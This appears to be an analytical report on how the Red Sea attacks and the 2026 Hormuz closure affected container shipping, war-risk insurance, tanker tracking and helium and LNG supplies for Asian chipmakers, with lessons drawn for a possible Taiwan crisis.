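A container line sells weekly departures, so each service needs one ship for every week of the round trip. In UNCTAD's example, a service between India and Europe needs eight ships for a 56-day round trip and nine if the trip grows to 63 days. A service from East Asia to northern Europe that takes 12 weeks through Suez needs 12 ships, but it needs at least 14 around the Cape, 17% more for the same cargo.

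BIMCO estimates that the diversion raised the worldwide demand for container ships by about 10%. The number of containers shipped also grew by 7.1% in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). The two changes multiply:

1.10 × 1.071 ≈ 1.18

Lines therefore needed about 18% more capacity, but the fleet grew by 10.1%, its fastest growth since 2008. Lines made up part of the difference by sailing faster, although going from 14 to 16 knots burns 31% more fuel per mile. Customers bid against each other for the remaining space, and the price of shipping from Shanghai to northern Europe reached $2,648 per TEU on 9 February 2024, three and a half times its level in early November.

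Prices also rose on routes far from the Red Sea, because shipping lines can move ships from one ocean to another. Rates from Shanghai to the American west coast, a route that does not pass near Suez, increased by 130% over the same three months. A drought contributed to the increase by cutting traffic through the Panama Canal, which sent some cargo for the eastern United States to west coast ports and on by rail. The Shanghai index of container rates peaked at 3,600 points in July 2024 and in December was still 93% above its level a year earlier.

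Higher freight rates more than covered the cost of the extra fuel. Maersk began 2024 forecasting an operating result between a loss of $5 billion and zero, and ended the year with a profit of $6.5 billion. Each shipping line had good reason to divert in early 2024, and the industry as a whole had little financial reason to return quickly to the Red Sea.

The return to Suez is slowly freeing ships. DHL expects the change to take another six to twelve months (Schuler, 2026, *Suez Canal Return Won't Resolve Global Shipping Congestion, DHL Warns*). More than 10% of the world's container fleet, about 3.6 million TEU, is waiting in congested ports. If a crisis began near Taiwan this winter, shipping lines would be regaining some spare capacity in theory, but they could use little of it immediately.

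### Factories, air freight and AI hardware

Several European car plants ran out of parts in early 2024. Tesla stopped most production at its plant near Berlin from 29 January to 11 February. Volvo Cars closed its plant in Ghent for three days while it waited for gearboxes, and Suzuki closed its Hungarian plant for a week because engines from Japan were late. These companies kept small stocks of heavy parts that came by sea from Asia. The stoppages were brief because a longer route causes only one gap in deliveries. After that, ships arrive as often as before, and the factory has two more weeks of parts at sea.

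Some companies switched to air freight. The freight data company Xeneta found that air cargo from Vietnam to Europe in the week to 14 January 2024 was 62% higher than a year earlier, much of it clothing. Others sent goods by ship to Dubai or Colombo and flew them on to Europe. Air cargo from Dubai to Europe more than doubled in the following weeks. The sea-air route costs less than flying all the way and takes far less time than sailing around Africa, but the route through Dubai relied on a Gulf airport, and the war of 2026 has since cut air cargo capacity there.

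No established estimate exists of any effect on AI accelerators or servers. UNCTAD named construction, cars, chemicals and machinery as industries that the disruption could hurt. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the three months to April 2024, when the diversion was at its height, was $22.6 billion, more than five times the figure a year earlier. The constraint on its sales was the supply of packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

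The diversion did not directly affect most of these goods, because they go by air. European data centres were more exposed, since the bulkier equipment they buy from Asia can come through Suez. Two more weeks at sea would matter to a builder on a tight schedule, but an extra $2,000 per TEU would not. The most likely indirect effect was on air freight, where spare car parts and clothing competed with servers for space. Airlines carried 11.3% more cargo in 2024 than in 2023, according to IATA, though online shopping accounted for much of that growth.

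### What the warships achieved

The United States announced a multinational naval operation, Prosperity Guardian, on 18 December 2023. Maersk decided this was enough protection to resume its Red Sea sailings. On 30 December a missile hit its ship Maersk Hangzhou, and a few hours later four Houthi boats tried to board it. American helicopters sank three of the boats, and the ship sailed on with its crew unhurt. Maersk still suspended its sailings again, and within a week it decided to send its ships around Africa for the foreseeable future.

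American and British forces began bombing Houthi launch sites in January 2024, and the European Union started its own escort operation, Aspides, in February. According to UNCTAD, the ship tonnage entering the Gulf of Aden fell by more than 70% between early December 2023 and early February 2024, as the warships were arriving. The US Navy reported firing nearly 400 missiles and shells at Houthi weapons in 15 months. Its warships shot down most of the weapons they fired at, but they could not protect every ship. Aspides usually had only two or three ships in the area, and neither the Magic Seas nor the Eternity C had an escort.

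A heavier American bombing campaign from March to May 2025 hit more than 1,000 targets. It ended with an agreement under which the Houthis stopped attacking American ships. Two months later they sank the merchant ships Magic Seas and Eternity C. Attacks on merchant ships stopped altogether only when the fighting in Gaza did. Container lines then waited another nine months before the first large return to the Red Sea.

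The escorts made some trade possible. The French line CMA CGM kept running a reduced Red Sea service, protected by French frigates. Ship & Bunker, citing Le Monde, reported in October 2026 that a frigate had shot down a drone threatening the 23,112-TEU CMA CGM Champs Elysees. A line with a few ships and a friendly navy could use convoys, but there were never enough warships to escort the 500 or more container ships that had gone around Africa by February 2024.

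In 2026 the American military has provided some air cover in Hormuz and none in the Red Sea, where the EU says it needs more ships. Khanna called Hormuz the easier of the two for that reason. But insurers were charging 6–9% in Hormuz in September, so the air cover had not convinced them it was safe.

### Sailing past Taiwan and sailing to it

Most ships in the waters around Taiwan are bound for China, Japan, South Korea or beyond, and they could avoid the danger by going east of the island. That detour is far shorter than the one around Africa and would tie up few ships. As in the Red Sea, the alternative route would limit insurance premiums, because owners won't pay much more for insurance than the detour would cost. Dyson (2026) reported that David Smith, a marine broker at McGill and Partners, thinks trouble in the Red Sea disrupts trade less than trouble in Hormuz because ships can avoid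 the Red Sea by other routes.

Ships bound for Taiwanese ports cannot avoid the danger by taking another route, so the cost of a diversion does not limit their premium. Owners either pay the rate offered or stay away. If China stopped only ships calling at Taiwan, passing ships might pay something like the 0.2–0.3% rate for a tanker without a Saudi connection, while a ship bound for Kaohsiung might face a rate closer to the 7% at Jizan.

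Eilat, Israel's only port on the Red Sea, is a closer parallel to Kaohsiung than the Suez Canal is. The port lost about 85% of its business within a month of the first attacks, and by July 2024 it was bankrupt. This had little effect on Israel's supplies, because importers moved car shipments to Ashdod and Haifa on the Mediterranean. Taiwan has ports on its east coast, but none of them can unload LNG.

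Gas carriers were also among the quickest ships to leave the Red Sea. UNCTAD reported that practically none were using the Suez Canal by February 2024, when smaller and cheaper ships were still going through. Gas carrier owners could still deliver their cargo by another route, but owners who refused to sail to Taiwan would probably sell the gas to other buyers.

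## The Strait of Hormuz since February 2026

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, tracking data showed only four ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and LNG. Many commentators blamed insurers for closing the strait, but the insurers replied that they were still offering cover and that owners feared for their ships and crews. The timing mostly supports the insurers, because traffic collapsed before any cancellations of cover took effect. But for a few days in early March owners could hardly buy hull cover for the strait, and they later paid up to 40 times the pre-war rate.

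### Nine months of disruption

Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned merchant ships on 28 February that the strait was no longer secure. Attacks on merchant ships began on 1 March, and Iran confirmed the closure the next day. On 4 March a projectile set fire to the engine room of the container ship Safeen Prestige, and two days later another strike sank a tug that had gone to help, killing four people. By 13 March attackers had hit or narrowly missed at least 22 commercial vessels in the region, according to a security assessment on the website of the insurance club West.

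Iran then began choosing which ships could pass. On 26 March it announced exemptions for ships linked to China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan, and it later set up an authority to issue permits and charge fees. The US Navy began a blockade of Iran's own ports on 13 April. The strait carried 1.9 million barrels of crude oil a day in March, down from 16.1 million before the war, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026). Qatar shipped no LNG through the strait until 10 May, and Asian chipmakers also lost their supply of Qatari helium.

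On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a preliminary peace agreement, and the American blockade ended. Shipowners used the truce mainly to get their ships out. The number of mainstream tankers trapped in the Gulf fell from more than 160 to 29, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Strait of Hormuz Brief* (2026). This count excludes the shadow fleet, the often ageing ships that carry sanctioned oil.

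The truce lasted less than four weeks. Attackers hit three tankers on 6 July, one of them carrying LNG, and an attack on the container ship GFS Galaxy killed a sailor on 12 July. The agreement collapsed the next day, and the US Navy resumed its blockade on 14 July. In early August, 65 ships that had entered the Gulf during the truce had still not left.

Some oil kept moving under American protection. For *No Lights, No Radio*, Longley (2026) interviewed a tanker captain who had spent three months shuttling through the strait. The ships sailed mostly at night, without lights or phones and with a single radar, often a mile from the coast of Oman. The captain steered by the coastline and lighthouses. American forces had been helping shippers plan routes around Iranian mines since early summer, and the US military said it had assisted thousands of ships.

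Attacks increased again in the autumn. Attackers struck nine tankers in the strait in the week to 5 October, the most in any week since the war began, according to Strategic Energy Map's traffic-tracking web page *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). They struck six vessels on 11 October. Two days later a projectile sank the container ship GFS Pride, though all 21 crew survived. The bulk carrier Cape Dao, damaged in September, also sank.

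The strait was still dangerous in early December. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy counted 33 strikes on commercial shipping in November, 18 of them on crude tankers, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). The US blockade continued, and Iran still held two container ships it had seized in April, the MSC Francesca and the Epaminondas. A British diplomat said 26 seafarers had been killed in the Middle East.

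### What the clubs cancelled

*Ship Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover Due to Iran Conflict* (Chow, Yap and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 March that Gard, Skuld, NorthStandard, the London P&I Club and the American Club would end war cover in the Gulf on 5 March, under notices dated 1 March. Beveridge (2026), the UK Club's chief underwriting officer, told members that the club's notice of 28 February would take effect at midnight on 3 March. Dyson reported that all 12 clubs in the International Group, which together insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, gave 72 hours' notice on parts of their war cover.

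The 12 clubs share their largest claims through a common pool, and the notices applied only to war cover outside it. Gard's *Notice of cancellation for war risks* (2026) ended war cover in the Gulf for charterers, traders and offshore units such as drilling rigs, and under some smaller products such as fixed-premium crew cover. Those customers kept their war cover elsewhere. Gard's reinsurers had cancelled their own cover for the Gulf on the same day.

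| Cover | Who buys it | What happened in early March |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual liability cover, with its war extension | Shipowners who belong to a club | Continued unchanged |
| Charterers' and traders' liability | Companies that hire ships | Cancelled for the Gulf; clubs mostly offered it again at a new price |
| Fixed-premium liability and crew cover | Owners outside the mutual system | Cancelled for the Gulf; buy-back available from some clubs |
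| Hull war cover | Shipowners, from other insurers | New terms for each voyage, and very few offers for the strait at first |
| Cargo war cover | Owners of the goods | Available at higher prices |

A shipowner with mutual cover was therefore still insured if a missile killed crew members or caused an oil spill. The notices more directly affected companies that hire ships. An oil trader that had chartered a tanker now had to buy back its liability cover before sending the ship to load. Several oil companies and trading houses suspended shipments in the first days, but most did so before the cancellations took effect.

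The Joint War Committee met on 2 March and published a wider listed area the next day. It added the waters around Bahrain, Djibouti, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar, according to Jonathan Saul (2026) of Reuters. Industry sources told Saul that the wider area closed gaps in which ships might have sailed without adequate cover.

### The price of cover

Dyson put the pre-war rate for the Gulf at around 0.25% of hull value. Claims Journal's *Lloyd's CEO Says It's Critical Mideast War Cover Stays Available* (2026) reported that on 16 March insiders put the cost of cover at about 5%, roughly five times what it had been in the first days of the war. Lin's *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (2026) gives rates from before and after the June agreement, and gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026) gives rates for July. LaRocco's *War Risk Claims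 Top $2 Billion as Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz* (2026) reported that rates had reached 10% by September.

The table applies each rate to a supertanker worth $140 million, LaRocco's figure for a typical one.

| Date | Share of hull value | Cost for a $140 million tanker | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | 0.25% | $0.35m | Peace | Dyson |
| 3 March | Up to 1% | Up to $1.4m | Gulf voyages that avoided the strait | Dyson |
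| 16 March | About 5% | $7m | Over two weeks of attacks | Claims Journal |
| Mid-June | 4.5–6% | $6.3–8.4m | Before the agreement | Lin |
| Late June | 3–4% | $4.2–5.6m | After the agreement | Lin |
| Early July | Under 2% | Under $2.8m | Before the new attacks | gCaptain |
| 9 July | 2–6% | $2.8–8.4m | Truce breaking down | gCaptain |
| Late July | 7.5–10% | $10.5–14m | Truce over, US blockade resumed | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
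| Early September | Up to 10% | Up to $14m | Attacks in Hormuz and the Red Sea | LaRocco |

Some shipowners had also paid as much as 10% at the height of the fighting in the spring. The rates from late July match or exceed the 7.5% that insurers charged for Kharg Island in May 1984. The July rates are quotes, and owners often pay less because insurers refund part of the premium as a no-claim discount if the ship comes through undamaged.

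A supertanker carries about two million barrels, so a $14 million premium adds $7 a barrel. David Osler of the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List told LaRocco that war-risk insurance was adding roughly $7 or $8 a barrel, which suggests many owners were paying close to the top rate. Such premiums are harder to absorb on cheaper cargoes. A $30 million bulk carrier with 60,000 tonnes of fertiliser would pay $3 million at 10%, or $50 a tonne. Lloyd's List Intelligence judged in late July that only the most profitable trades could support such premiums.

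### Insurance or danger

Several observers blamed the closure on insurance. On 3 March Bilal Bassiouni of the risk adviser Pangea-Risk told Dyson that the strait was effectively closed because many companies had stopped insuring ships in transit. Argus Media expected traffic to stay low for as long as clubs and insurers refused war cover. Alkudsi (2026) went further in *The Underwriter's War*, arguing that underwriters' pricing in London could shut the strait "without a shot".

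When Alkudsi's essay appeared on 5 March, attackers had hit or narrowly missed at least 12 merchant ships in four days and killed five people, so the claim that no one fired at ships is wrong. The exact number of missiles is unknown, because records often describe the weapon only as an unknown projectile and some attackers used drones or unmanned boats. The attacks continued all year. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, recorded a rocket hitting a bulk carrier in the strait on 15 August and killing a crew member (JMIC, 2026). By mid-October the International Maritime Organization had confirmed more than 100 incidents.

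The order of events in the first week is the best test of the two explanations. For the first four dates below, the transit counts are those Veetil and Vemmarath report from PortWatch, a tracking platform run by the International Monetary Fund and the University of Oxford. The counts for 3–5 March come from the Joint Maritime Information Center.

| Date | Ships through the strait | Attacks and threats | Insurance |
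|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 86 | None | Cover at about 0.25% |
| 28 February | 51 | Air war begins; Iran warns ships | UK Club gives notice |
| 1 March | 18 | Five ships hit or nearly hit | Gard, Skuld and others give notice |
| 2 March | 4 | Two ships | Joint War Committee meets |
| 3 March | 5 or fewer | Four ships | Listed area widened; UK Club's cancellation takes effect at midnight |
| 4 March | 5 or fewer | One ship | Few offers of hull cover for the strait |
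| 5 March | 5 or fewer | One ship | Most other clubs' cancellations take effect |

Traffic on 2 March was 95% lower than on 26 February, although no cancellation had yet taken effect. The steepest part of the fall may have come before the first attack. *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models for Rapid, Multi-scenario Analysis* (2026), a study of the energy crisis, puts the drop in regional traffic at roughly 70% within hours of Iran's warning. PortWatch's count for 28 February shows a smaller drop, probably because it includes ships that had passed before the warning.

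Some ships could have stopped because their owners could not get hull cover, even though the clubs' notices had not yet run out. Hull insurers could react faster than the clubs. They were already charging an additional premium for the Gulf in February, so owners had to agree terms for each voyage, and underwriters could stop quoting without notice. The broker David Smith told Dyson on 3 March that an owner who wanted to send a tanker through the strait might struggle to find an underwriter, and the same may have been true on 1 March.

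That gap in cover lasted only a few days. By 5 March the broker Arthur J. Gallagher and the Lloyd's Market Association had both said that underwriters were offering cover. The International Union of Marine Insurance, an association of national insurers' bodies, said that cover was still available voyage by voyage, according to Schuler's *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages* (2026). Traffic stayed low, which suggests that a lack of cover was not the main obstacle. On 11 March the Joint Maritime Information Center still counted no more than five ships a day, against a normal 138, according to Argus Media's *Traffic through Hormuz remains minimal* (2026).

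Three weeks into the war, the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) said that masters and owners were staying away because they judged the danger to crews and ships too high. The association represents the firms that sell the cover, so it had an interest in this explanation. Its main evidence was a survey in which 88% of respondents were still willing to insure hulls against war. The survey covered the week after the fighting began, and willingness to quote is weak evidence of the price or amount of cover on offer. The association also pointed to practical dangers that insurance could not remove. Salvage vessels might not be available, ships were short of fuel and stores, and owners could not be sure which port would accept a damaged ship.

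More persuasive evidence that insurance was not the obstacle came in July, when the truce was breaking down. Two brokers and two underwriters told Bloomberg that they were receiving fewer requests for quotes for the strait, according to gCaptain. Simon Lockwood of the broker Willis said that terms were still available. If insurance had been the obstacle, owners would have been asking for cover and failing to get it.

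After the June truce, war-risk rates were still at least 12 times the pre-war level, but daily transits had risen from fewer than 10 in early March to 35 on 22 June, according to Lin. Owners were willing to pay rates of 3–4% once they thought their ships would get through.

Price and danger were never completely separate, since insurers charged more as attacks increased. But danger alone does not explain how much traffic used the strait. Attackers struck 33 times in November, yet around the start of December about 10–12 million barrels of oil a day were passing through, at least five times the March figure for crude. Owners returned because American forces protected the route and freight rates were extremely high. In October, hiring a supertanker from the Gulf to Asia cost close to $1.4 million a day. Each ship also faced less risk when the same number of attacks was spread over many more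 voyages.

Ships bound for Taiwan could stop just as quickly after a credible threat from China, well before a 72-hour notice expired. The ports might then stay empty even if insurers confirmed that cover was available. Protection and high freight rates brought tankers back to Hormuz, but only after several months, far longer than Taiwan's gas would last.

### Ships that switch off their transponders

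Large ships must carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, and PortWatch and most news reports use those signals to count traffic. In the strait, many crews switched off their transponders so that Iranian forces could not use the signals to find their ships. In early March, the tanker Pola stopped transmitting east of the strait while heading for Oman and reappeared off Dubai after passing through. Electronic interference near the Emirati port of Fujairah also made ships harder to track by disrupting their reported positions.

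The number of hidden ships can be estimated if analysts know what share of traffic is "dark", meaning that it sails without a signal:

actual transits = visible transits ÷ (1 − dark share)

The share of tanker transits made dark, with transponders off, rose from 42% to 55% and then to nearly 70% over three weeks in July, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence. The firm counted 39 transits in the week of 20–26 July, more than three times the roughly 12 that transponders alone would have shown. Only one of the 22 ships in that total with no Iranian link was visible. The firm revises its weekly totals upwards as it finds more dark transits, so the latest figure is usually too low.

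Analysts find these ships in several ways. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, uses satellite radar, which detects a ship's hull whether or not it is transmitting. Others look for tankers that have loaded in the Gulf and then turn up outside it. Energy Connects' *Dark Hormuz Transits Mount in Sign of Bigger Flows* (2026) reports that the supertanker Kiara M appeared off the Omani port of Sohar in June, about a week after loading two million barrels of Iraqi crude, although no tracker had seen it cross the strait. Cargo-tracking firms such as Kpler and Vortexa combine such evidence with loading and delivery records to estimate how much oil has moved.

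Transponder counts and cargo estimates roughly agreed in March, but by October they were far apart.

| Period | Ships visible by transponder | Estimated oil through the strait |
|---|---|---|
| March | Fewer than 3 ships a day, down 96% from February | 1.9 million barrels of crude a day, down 88% |
| Early October | 0.6 tankers a day, down 99% from the pre-war average | 8.5 million barrels of crude a day, down about 40% |
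| Early December | 6% of pre-war crossings | 10–12 million barrels a day |

Even if every tanker visible in October had been a fully loaded supertanker, they would have carried only 1.2 million barrels a day, a seventh of Kpler's estimate. Nearly all the oil was therefore leaving on ships that PortWatch did not detect. Transponder counts are still a reasonable guide to the first week of the war, because the independent oil figures for March show almost as large a fall.

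The cargo estimates are also hard to compare because they change quickly and cover different flows. Kpler's estimate of crude exports fell from 13.2 million barrels a day in the week to 29 September to 8.5 million in the week to 7 October, as attacks reached their weekly record. JPMorgan's estimate of 17.5 million barrels a day, reported by Longley, is for flows through the Gulf as a whole and may include oil that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates send by pipeline to ports outside the strait. Vortexa found that Gulf oil flows were at 81% of their pre-war level in September, but that figure excludes Iranian oil.

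The recovery was also mainly in oil. Most container ships left the Red Sea during the attacks there, but Veetil and Vemmarath estimate that 40–55% of oil traffic continued throughout. In Hormuz, crude traffic at first fell to 12% of its pre-war volume, so tanker owners were no more willing to take the risk than container lines had been in the Red Sea. They returned only because of protection, profit and secrecy. Secrecy would be harder to achieve near Taiwan, because China could watch the few terminals where tankers have to unload.

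### Claims and capacity

By early September, insurers faced about $2 billion in war-risk claims from more than 70 cases, according to Osler. Osler thought only the Baltimore bridge payout was larger among marine losses of the past decade or so. These figures came before the October sinkings. *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge* (Sellers, 2026) reported the second total loss on 14 October.

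Osler expected much higher premium income to offset the claims, and a rough calculation shows how it could. Claims of $2 billion from 70 cases average about $29 million each. At 8.5 million barrels a day, a week's exports fill about 30 supertankers, which make 60 transits if each enters empty and leaves loaded. On that basis, the nine attacks in the record week affected 15% of transits and cost insurers an average of about $4.3 million per transit. The real share was probably lower, because smaller tankers and other ships also used the strait. In September insurers were charging 6–9% of a ship's value, or $8.4–12.6 million for a $140 million tanker. Even a no-claim discount of half would leave them $4.2–6.3 million, about enough to cover the losses in the worst week of the war.

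Insurers offered less cover at first. Besides the clubs and their reinsurers, the Japanese insurer MS&AD suspended several kinds of war cover around Iran and Israel. High premiums then drew insurers back. On 19 June the insurer Chubb joined Lloyd's syndicates in a new group offering up to $200 million of hull and liability cover and another $200 million for cargo. Chubb was already managing a $40 billion reinsurance programme for the US government, but few shipowners had used it at first. In September, Paul Western, a war underwriter at Markel, said in Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers have stepped up despite war-risk disruption* (2026) that the market had changed its prices and terms without abandoning its customers.

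Insurers still offered different terms to different customers. After the Houthis declared their blockade, reinsurers excluded ships with any Saudi connection from standard charterers' liability cover, although charterers could buy it separately at a much higher price. Saudi officials went to London in August to discuss a state guarantee that would bring the cost down. Chinese and Indian owners were reportedly getting better terms from insurers in their own regions, which let some of them keep trading when others could not afford to.

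The largest claims may still be to come. In June the insurer Allianz estimated that ships and cargo worth $125 billion were trapped in the Gulf, according to Claims Journal's *Ship Insurers Set for Major Claims From Iran War, Allianz Says* (2026). Many ships have left since, but in early August Lloyd's List Intelligence counted more than 70 that had been stuck there since the war began. Under policies with a twelve-month waiting period, their owners could claim a total loss from 28 February 2027. If 70 were still trapped then, at an average value of $50 million, the claims would total $3.5 billion, more than insurers had faced from all the attacks up to September.

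## Helium and gas for Asian chipmakers during the Hormuz closure

Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025 and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. Chip plants cannot work without helium, so the closure of the strait in March 2026 tested how they cope with losing a material that comes by sea. The big Asian chipmakers kept producing, although analysts had expected production to suffer within weeks and helium prices doubled and later tripled. Taiwan also managed without most of the LNG it had been buying from Qatar. Both outcomes depended on ships from other countries, which could still reach Taiwanese and South Korean ports.

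### What helium does in a chip plant

Chipmakers use helium mainly to carry heat away from wafers. During etching, a machine cuts circuit patterns into a wafer with ionised gas inside a vacuum chamber. The gas heats the wafer, which cannot cool by itself because a vacuum barely conducts heat. The machine therefore blows a thin layer of helium between the wafer and the cold plate that holds it. If some parts of the wafer ran hotter than others, the etching would be uneven.

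Helium conducts heat about six times as well as air and does not react with anything in the chamber. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better, but it is flammable. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium, according to a physicist in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* lists several other uses. Helium cools the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, carries reactive chemicals in the machines that deposit thin films, and helps find leaks in vacuum equipment, because its atoms pass through gaps too small for other gases. Data centres also depend on helium, since most hard drives of 10 terabytes or more contain it to reduce drag on the spinning disks.

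### Why chipmakers cannot hold large stocks

Helium turns liquid only at about –269°C. Gas companies ship it as a liquid in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each and keep it cold for 35 to 48 days (Chan 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). After that the helium warms, turns back into gas and escapes through the relief valves. The standard cargo war clauses would probably not cover this loss, because they exclude losses caused by delay.

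Producers can store helium for years as a gas in underground salt caverns, but only three large ones exist, in Texas, Germany and Russia. Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea therefore rely on regular deliveries and fairly small stocks. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) lists the stocks that several companies reported in March, and Lichtenberg's *The AI economy runs on helium* (2026) gives a lower figure for the South Korean companies.

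| Holder | Reported stock | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chip plant | About six weeks | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC | More than two months | TrendForce |
| Winbond, a Taiwanese memory maker | Three to six months of critical gases and materials | TrendForce |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | About six months | TrendForce |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | Until at least June, or about four months | Lichtenberg |

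A six-month stock cannot consist only of liquid helium in ordinary containers, because some of it would boil off before the plant used it. The figure probably includes compressed gas in cylinders, or helium that suppliers have promised from their own caverns, which is useful only while ships can deliver it.

### How much came from Qatar

South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan probably relied on Qatar even more. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier.

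TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese site TechNews, put Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at only about 30%, with another 30% from the United States and the rest from other countries and domestic sources. Hsiao's figure covers other rare gases besides helium, and the TechNews figure may count recycled gas as a domestic source, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Later trade data fit the higher figure better. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that the United States had replaced Qatar as the leading supplier by mid-July, which would have been a minor change if the two countries had started level, as in the TechNews figures.

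### The damaged plant and the closed strait

Qatar extracts helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, its LNG complex, so helium production stops when LNG production does. QatarEnergy, the state energy company, halted production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, which releases a supplier from its contracts because of events beyond its control. More strikes on 18 and 19 March damaged two of the country's 14 LNG production lines, which account for 17% of its export capacity. The company expected repairs to take years and the damage to reduce its helium exports by 14%.

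The other lines stood idle because ships could not collect the gas. In June a person familiar with the plant told Reuters that the undamaged lines could reach full output within a month. The difficulty, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026), would be getting ships in and loading them. If Qatar supplied a third of the world's helium, the loss divides roughly like this:

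- damage to the plant: 33% × 14% ≈ 5% of world supply
- the closed strait: 33% × 86% ≈ 28% of world supply

Cheaper war-risk insurance might have helped persuade some owners to send ships, which could have reduced the larger part of the loss, but it could not repair the production lines. The shipping and production losses are also connected. *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (Asian Oil and Gas, 2026) reports that QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said in September that equipment for new LNG lines could not reach Qatar while the strait was closed.

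About 200 of the insulated containers used to ship helium were also stuck in the Middle East. Replacing Qatari helium with American helium requires more containers, because each one makes fewer deliveries a year. A ship takes about two weeks from Qatar to Taiwan and about four from Texas through the Panama Canal. Four weeks at sea also uses up most of the time before the helium starts to escape.

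### The forecasts of March and what followed

Nine days after the shutdown, Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reported concern for South Korea's chip industry. Later in March, the site wrote that chip plants were weeks away from being affected. Helium spot prices had doubled, and analysts quoted by TrendForce thought they could rise from about $500 to $2,000 per thousand cubic feet.

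In May, the research firm TechInsights found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production (Hutcheson, 2026, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*). TSMC told investors it expected material supply to have no near-term impact on its operations. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected higher costs to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026, or about $8 million on quarterly sales of roughly $1.6 billion.

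Hutcheson had predicted in March that the industry would cope, so he had a stake in the result. Ten weeks of sales figures also could not prove much, since an advanced chip takes about three months to make. But later reports supported his prediction. At the end of June, the German chipmaker Infineon and the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, found no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

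The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth had been closer to the mark than most of the headlines. He told the Associated Press in March that the shortage would arrive in a few weeks, but that suppliers would serve chipmakers and hospitals first. The numbers help to explain why a shortage of helium did not become a shortage of chips. Moody's, the credit rating agency, put the world's supply in 2025 at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at about 170 million. Qatar produced 63 million:

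184 – 63 = 121 million cubic metres left, 49 million short of demand

Chip companies use about a quarter of all helium, some 43 million cubic metres, according to Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Producers unaffected by the closure still made nearly three times what chip companies needed. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's told the reporters that chip companies have the profit margins to outbid nearly every other user.

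It also helped that suppliers had stored helium in caverns before the war. The newest cavern, which the gas company Linde opened in Texas in July 2025, can hold more than 85 million cubic metres. If it had been full, it could have covered the whole gap for about 20 months. According to TrendForce, Linde and its American competitor Air Products also signed more long-term contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix, at higher prices. In late March, the French gas company Air Liquide opened a plant near the port of Taichung to widen the choice of suppliers in Taiwan.

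TSMC also recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, so it needs to buy at most a fifth as much as it would without recovery. Samsung had installed its recovery system on only some production lines and estimated that extending it to all of them would cut its helium use by 18.6%. Plants will always need some fresh helium, because the gas released in leak tests is almost impossible to collect.

### Shortages again in the autumn

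The shortage worsened in the second half of the year, partly because other producers kept more of their helium at home. Russia had imposed temporary export controls in April, and China temporarily banned exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, read the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. It probably removed little helium from the market, since Chinese companies can make only about 1.2 million cubic metres a year of the purest grade.

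Spot helium prices had tripled by 18 October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026), but spot sales are normally only about 2% of the market, and most buyers have long-term contracts. The price increase at Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, is a better guide to what an ordinary customer paid. The company raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

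On 23 October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. The government no longer has a helium reserve to release, because it finished selling its helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024 (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). Kornbluth thought the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait reopened (Marketplace, *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*, 2026). European buyers were also struggling to secure supplies.

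The clearest effect on a chipmaker was in the United States. By early November, one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, which has a plant in Minnesota, had restricted its deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis who follows the helium market, had not heard of any company closing a plant. South Korea's chip exports reached a record in November, which makes a serious loss of output there unlikely, even allowing for higher prices. If the shortage deepened, chipmakers would probably protect AI chips first. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics expected them to favor products with higher margins, so the shortage might affect buyers of phones and cars before buyers of accelerators.

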